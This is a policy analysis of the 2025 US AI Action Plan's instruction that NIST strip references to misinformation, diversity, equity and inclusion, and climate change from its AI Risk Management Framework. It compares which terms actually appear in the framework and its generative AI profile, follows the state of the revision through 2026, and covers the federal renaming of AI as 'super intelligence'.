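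Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of how many companies use the profile. Such a survey would be difficult because companies don't register with NIST and may adopt ten of its actions or two hundred. Respondents would also need to distinguish the profile from the framework, and KPMG's label suggests that this is hard even for specialists. Law firms' notes show that advisers knew about the profile and recommended it, but not how many clients took the advice.

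## The 2025 directive and what followed

The first changes at NIST came before the Action Plan and concerned the AI Safety Institute, the part of the agency that tested advanced models. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent new terms to the institute's outside research partners. NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the terms, and it asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Wired also reported that NIST had dropped work on authenticating content and tracking its provenance, which had been a main theme of the profile the previous summer.

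In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the center kept much of the institute's technical work, including testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers.

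### The instruction and its legal weight

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23. The instruction to NIST appears in a section on free speech and "American values", according to the copy in AGORA, a public database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Under the plan, the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, should revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration set no deadline and suggested no replacement text.

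The AI Action Plan justifies the instruction by saying that developers should build AI systems with free expression in mind, that government policy should not interfere with that goal, and that AI the government buys should objectively reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The next item on the plan's list would limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

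These reasons are about what a chatbot tells its users. The AI RMF is about how an organization manages risk, but it could affect a chatbot's answers if a cautious developer sees misinformation listed as a risk and suppresses opinions that officials dislike.

The instruction is one of the plan's "Recommended Policy Actions". The plan is neither a statute nor an executive order, and this item places no requirements on companies. The recommendation is less optional for NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary answers to the president. NIST wrote on its website that the plan had "tasked" it with the revision.

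The plan also asks the White House budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal rules, "guidance documents" and other policies that unnecessarily hinder AI. This item doesn't name the profile, but the profile is a guidance document, so officials could try to withdraw it on that ground. They would have to explain how a voluntary guide hinders AI, and there is no sign that they have tried to withdraw it.

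### Where the three subjects appear

The text and tables of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contain only one of the three subjects by name.

| Subject | AI RMF 1.0 | The profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | Absent | In the risk category on information integrity and in three suggested actions |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Named in the heading of Govern 3 and in Appendix A, both times with "accessibility" added | No full phrase, but "workforce diversity" in Appendix A and advice on diverse teams in several places |
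| Climate change | Absent, though environmental harm appears often | Absent, though carbon emissions appear in the section on environmental impacts and in one action |

In the heading of Govern 3, NIST asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. In Appendix A, it lists experts in that field among the people who may help design a system. Both phrases would be quick to delete.

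A broader reading of the directive would affect more of the text. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, with diversity including disciplines and expertise as well as demographics. Under Map 1.2, the people who work out a system's context should reflect "demographic diversity". NIST has to decide whether these passages refer to diversity, equity and inclusion or just give advice on choosing a team.

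Read literally, the instruction to remove references to climate change does not require NIST to delete the framework's passages on environmental impact. The framework mentions the energy demands of heavy computing, and Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. An organization could assess all of this, including its water use and electricity bill, without considering the climate.

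The mismatch is clearest for misinformation. The word does not appear in the framework, which the administration named, so NIST has no mention of it to remove there. It appears only in the profile, which the administration did not name, and which has a whole risk category on the subject and 73 actions tagged with that category. The diversity language is mainly in the framework, and climate change is in neither document.

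Perhaps the administration thought of the AI RMF as including its companion documents, or perhaps nobody searched the text before issuing the instruction. NIST seems to have read the instruction narrowly, since it wrote "NIST AI RMF (1.0)" when restating it online, and the plan gives no version number. On that reading, the instruction does not cover the profile.

Changes to the framework could still affect the profile's tables. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12, the profile's four actions under it would no longer match anything in the framework. Rewording the heading of Govern 3 would not cause this problem, because the profile includes only one subcategory from that group, Govern 3.2, which is about who oversees an AI system.

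### What the administration kept

The Action Plan gives NIST several new tasks. It describes sectors such as health care as slow to adopt AI, partly because they lack clear standards for governance and risk, and calls for NIST to bring together companies, researchers and public bodies to develop national standards for particular fields. It also calls for NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines that federal agencies can use to evaluate their own AI systems, and for CAISI to host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.

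The plan's security work overlaps heavily with the profile. The plan calls for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. It also calls for NIST to help make AI part of the standards and methods that incident response teams use. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. AGORA lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and safeguards against deepfakes among the plan's main subjects.

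One of those safeguards concerns faked evidence in court. The administration asked NIST to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its program for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline. A forged recording meant to deceive a judge is disinformation under the profile's definition, so part of the profile's work on information integrity continues under another name.

Shortly after the instruction to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, the administration also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The administration evidently accepts that a government laboratory can judge whether a Chinese model's output is slanted.

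### The case for the directive and the case against

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued for the administration that AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". Trump gave the most concrete example of such bias in Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", which he signed the day the Action Plan was released. An image generator had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers because, according to the order, its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy.

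This is a fair example of a correction for one bias producing false output, but it is weak evidence against NIST. The best-known such case, Google's Gemini, dates from February 2024, before the profile existed, and nothing in the AI RMF recommends altering historical pictures. In the framework, NIST treats accuracy as part of being "valid and reliable" and warns that managing one characteristic of trustworthy AI can weaken another.

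Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". Tori Noble and Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the executive order would discourage companies from reducing bias and so make models less accurate. Both objections mainly concerned the rules for federal contractors. Oduro's 2024 criticism of the profile is closer to the AI RMF because it treats discrimination as a safety problem, so a medical tool that fails more often for one group of patients counts as faulty.

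Vance and Jain both fear that officials will decide what AI systems may present as true, but they disagree about which policy does this. A company can lose federal business if it fails the test for ideological bias, but it faces no direct penalty for ignoring the AI RMF. The contracting rule therefore puts more pressure on speech than the voluntary guidance did, which weakens the administration's free-speech argument for the deletions. The argument still has some force because some companies treat NIST's advice as an expectation.

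### What a deletion would change

Neither document required anyone to manage these harms, so deleting text can only remove advice. The amount depends on whether NIST deletes individual words or whole subcategories.

The instruction does not name the profile, but the three profile actions that contain "misinformation" show how much removing the word would change. MP-5.1-002 would change little, because it also lists disinformation, deepfakes and tampered content. Under MS-1.1-002, organizations would still look for patterns associated with manipulation. The change to MG-2.2-005 would be larger. That action covers checking output for harmful content, potential misinformation, weapons information and intimate images, and without the word it would no longer clearly cover ordinary falsehoods. Other actions would still cover them, such as MP-2.3-003 on fact-checking and MG-3.2-005 on filtering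 out false content.

The framework would be similarly robust if NIST cut the phrase from Govern 3, because organizations would still find advice on evaluating fairness and bias under Measure 2.11, and discrimination law would still apply to them. Deleting Measure 2.12 would have more effect, because it is the AI RMF's only subcategory devoted to environmental impact. A company that works through the list line by line would probably stop assessing that impact.

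Even small deletions can matter because compliance staff search for terms and copy headings into their own policies, so a harm the guidance doesn't name is easier to overlook. The effect is probably modest for misinformation, since companies have their own reasons to avoid selling products that make things up. It is likely to be larger for harms to people who aren't their customers.

### Whether the original wording was political

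NIST's framework used "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility," the Biden administration's standard phrase for its own workforce policy, which President Biden had used in the title of a 2021 executive order. NIST did not need the phrase to make its practical point, and made that point better in Govern 3.1 by asking for people with different expertise and backgrounds. NIST also asserts in the framework that diverse teams share ideas more openly and notice more problems. This is plausible, but NIST cites no evidence for it there.

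The 2020 act that called for the framework, however, lists fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness that NIST should define. NIST's account of bias is also fairly technical. It covers unrepresentative samples and errors in human judgment, which NIST points out can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. An evaluator can measure whether a system works worse for some people without taking a position on diversity programs.

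The environmental language is a mixed case. NIST's references to "our planet" and sustainability in the executive summary reflect a choice of values, but a data center's energy use is a physical quantity that a measurement agency can reasonably ask about. The administration's case is therefore strongest against the heading of Govern 3, and removing that heading would also do the least harm.

### The state of the revision

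In June 2026 NIST's main web page for the framework still had the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised". In August the online edition had a similar notice, with a warning that its pages might change as new versions became available. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan. That is nearly as long as NIST took to develop the original.

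Deleting two phrases would not take that long. NIST has not publicly explained the delay. It may be planning a larger revision, which would make sense given how much AI has changed since January 2023, or the work may have stalled.

NIST set rules for revisions in the 2023 document. A minor revision would be version 1.1, and a major one would change the first number. NIST promised a table recording the date and description of each change, so readers should be able to see what it removed. It also promised to update the framework through an open process to which all interested parties could contribute, and expected a formal review with outside input by 2028. A White House instruction to delete three subjects fits poorly with a consensus process, although NIST could still publish a draft and invite comments.

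The profile appears to be unchanged. Its publication page was online in April 2026, and in June NIST's main AI RMF page still presented it as a way to identify generative AI risks. In August, NIST's catalog record still listed the original authors and the date July 26, 2024. NIST may have made a small correction to the text that these pages don't show, but nothing in them suggests that it has withdrawn or replaced the profile.

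### NIST's other work in 2026

NIST has kept building on the framework while revising it. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a new AI RMF profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to point operators to specific risk management practices for AI-enabled tools. If the revision changes the framework's subcategories, NIST will have to adjust the new profile as well.

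Much of the other work is about testing. In July NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Data that developers have never seen make a better test because a model cannot have learned the answers in training. NIST also asked for comments by October 6 on the TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems.

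Two publications from November 2026 address subjects that the profile left unfinished. One reports on a workshop about managing AI incidents, which had no formal reporting channel in 2024. The other is a draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives someone compared with the tools they already have. The profile's finding on biological attacks concerned uplift, and a common method would make such comparisons easier to repeat as models improve.

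### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Researchers normally reserve the term for AI far more capable than people, but in federal documents it now also covers ordinary systems, such as a hospital's summarizing tool.

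NIST began changing its website almost immediately. By September 30 the AI program in its Information Technology Laboratory had become the "SI Program", and NIST said it was updating its communications "as directed". CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, also renamed its guide to AI and cybersecurity. Its *Cyber SI Profile* uses the new name even when describing working sessions held in the spring, months before the order. By October the term was appearing in routine announcements. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among technology risks, next to privacy and supply chains.

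The replacement was fairly mechanical. The laboratory's page now describes more than 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research", and one heading on the page still has "AI" while the sentence below it has "SI". The program's work is still described as measurement, testing and standards.

The AI Risk Management Framework kept its name, at least at first. On September 30, it was still listed under that name in the menu of the topic page now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST created nine years before the order. The planned profile for critical infrastructure also still had "AI" in its title.
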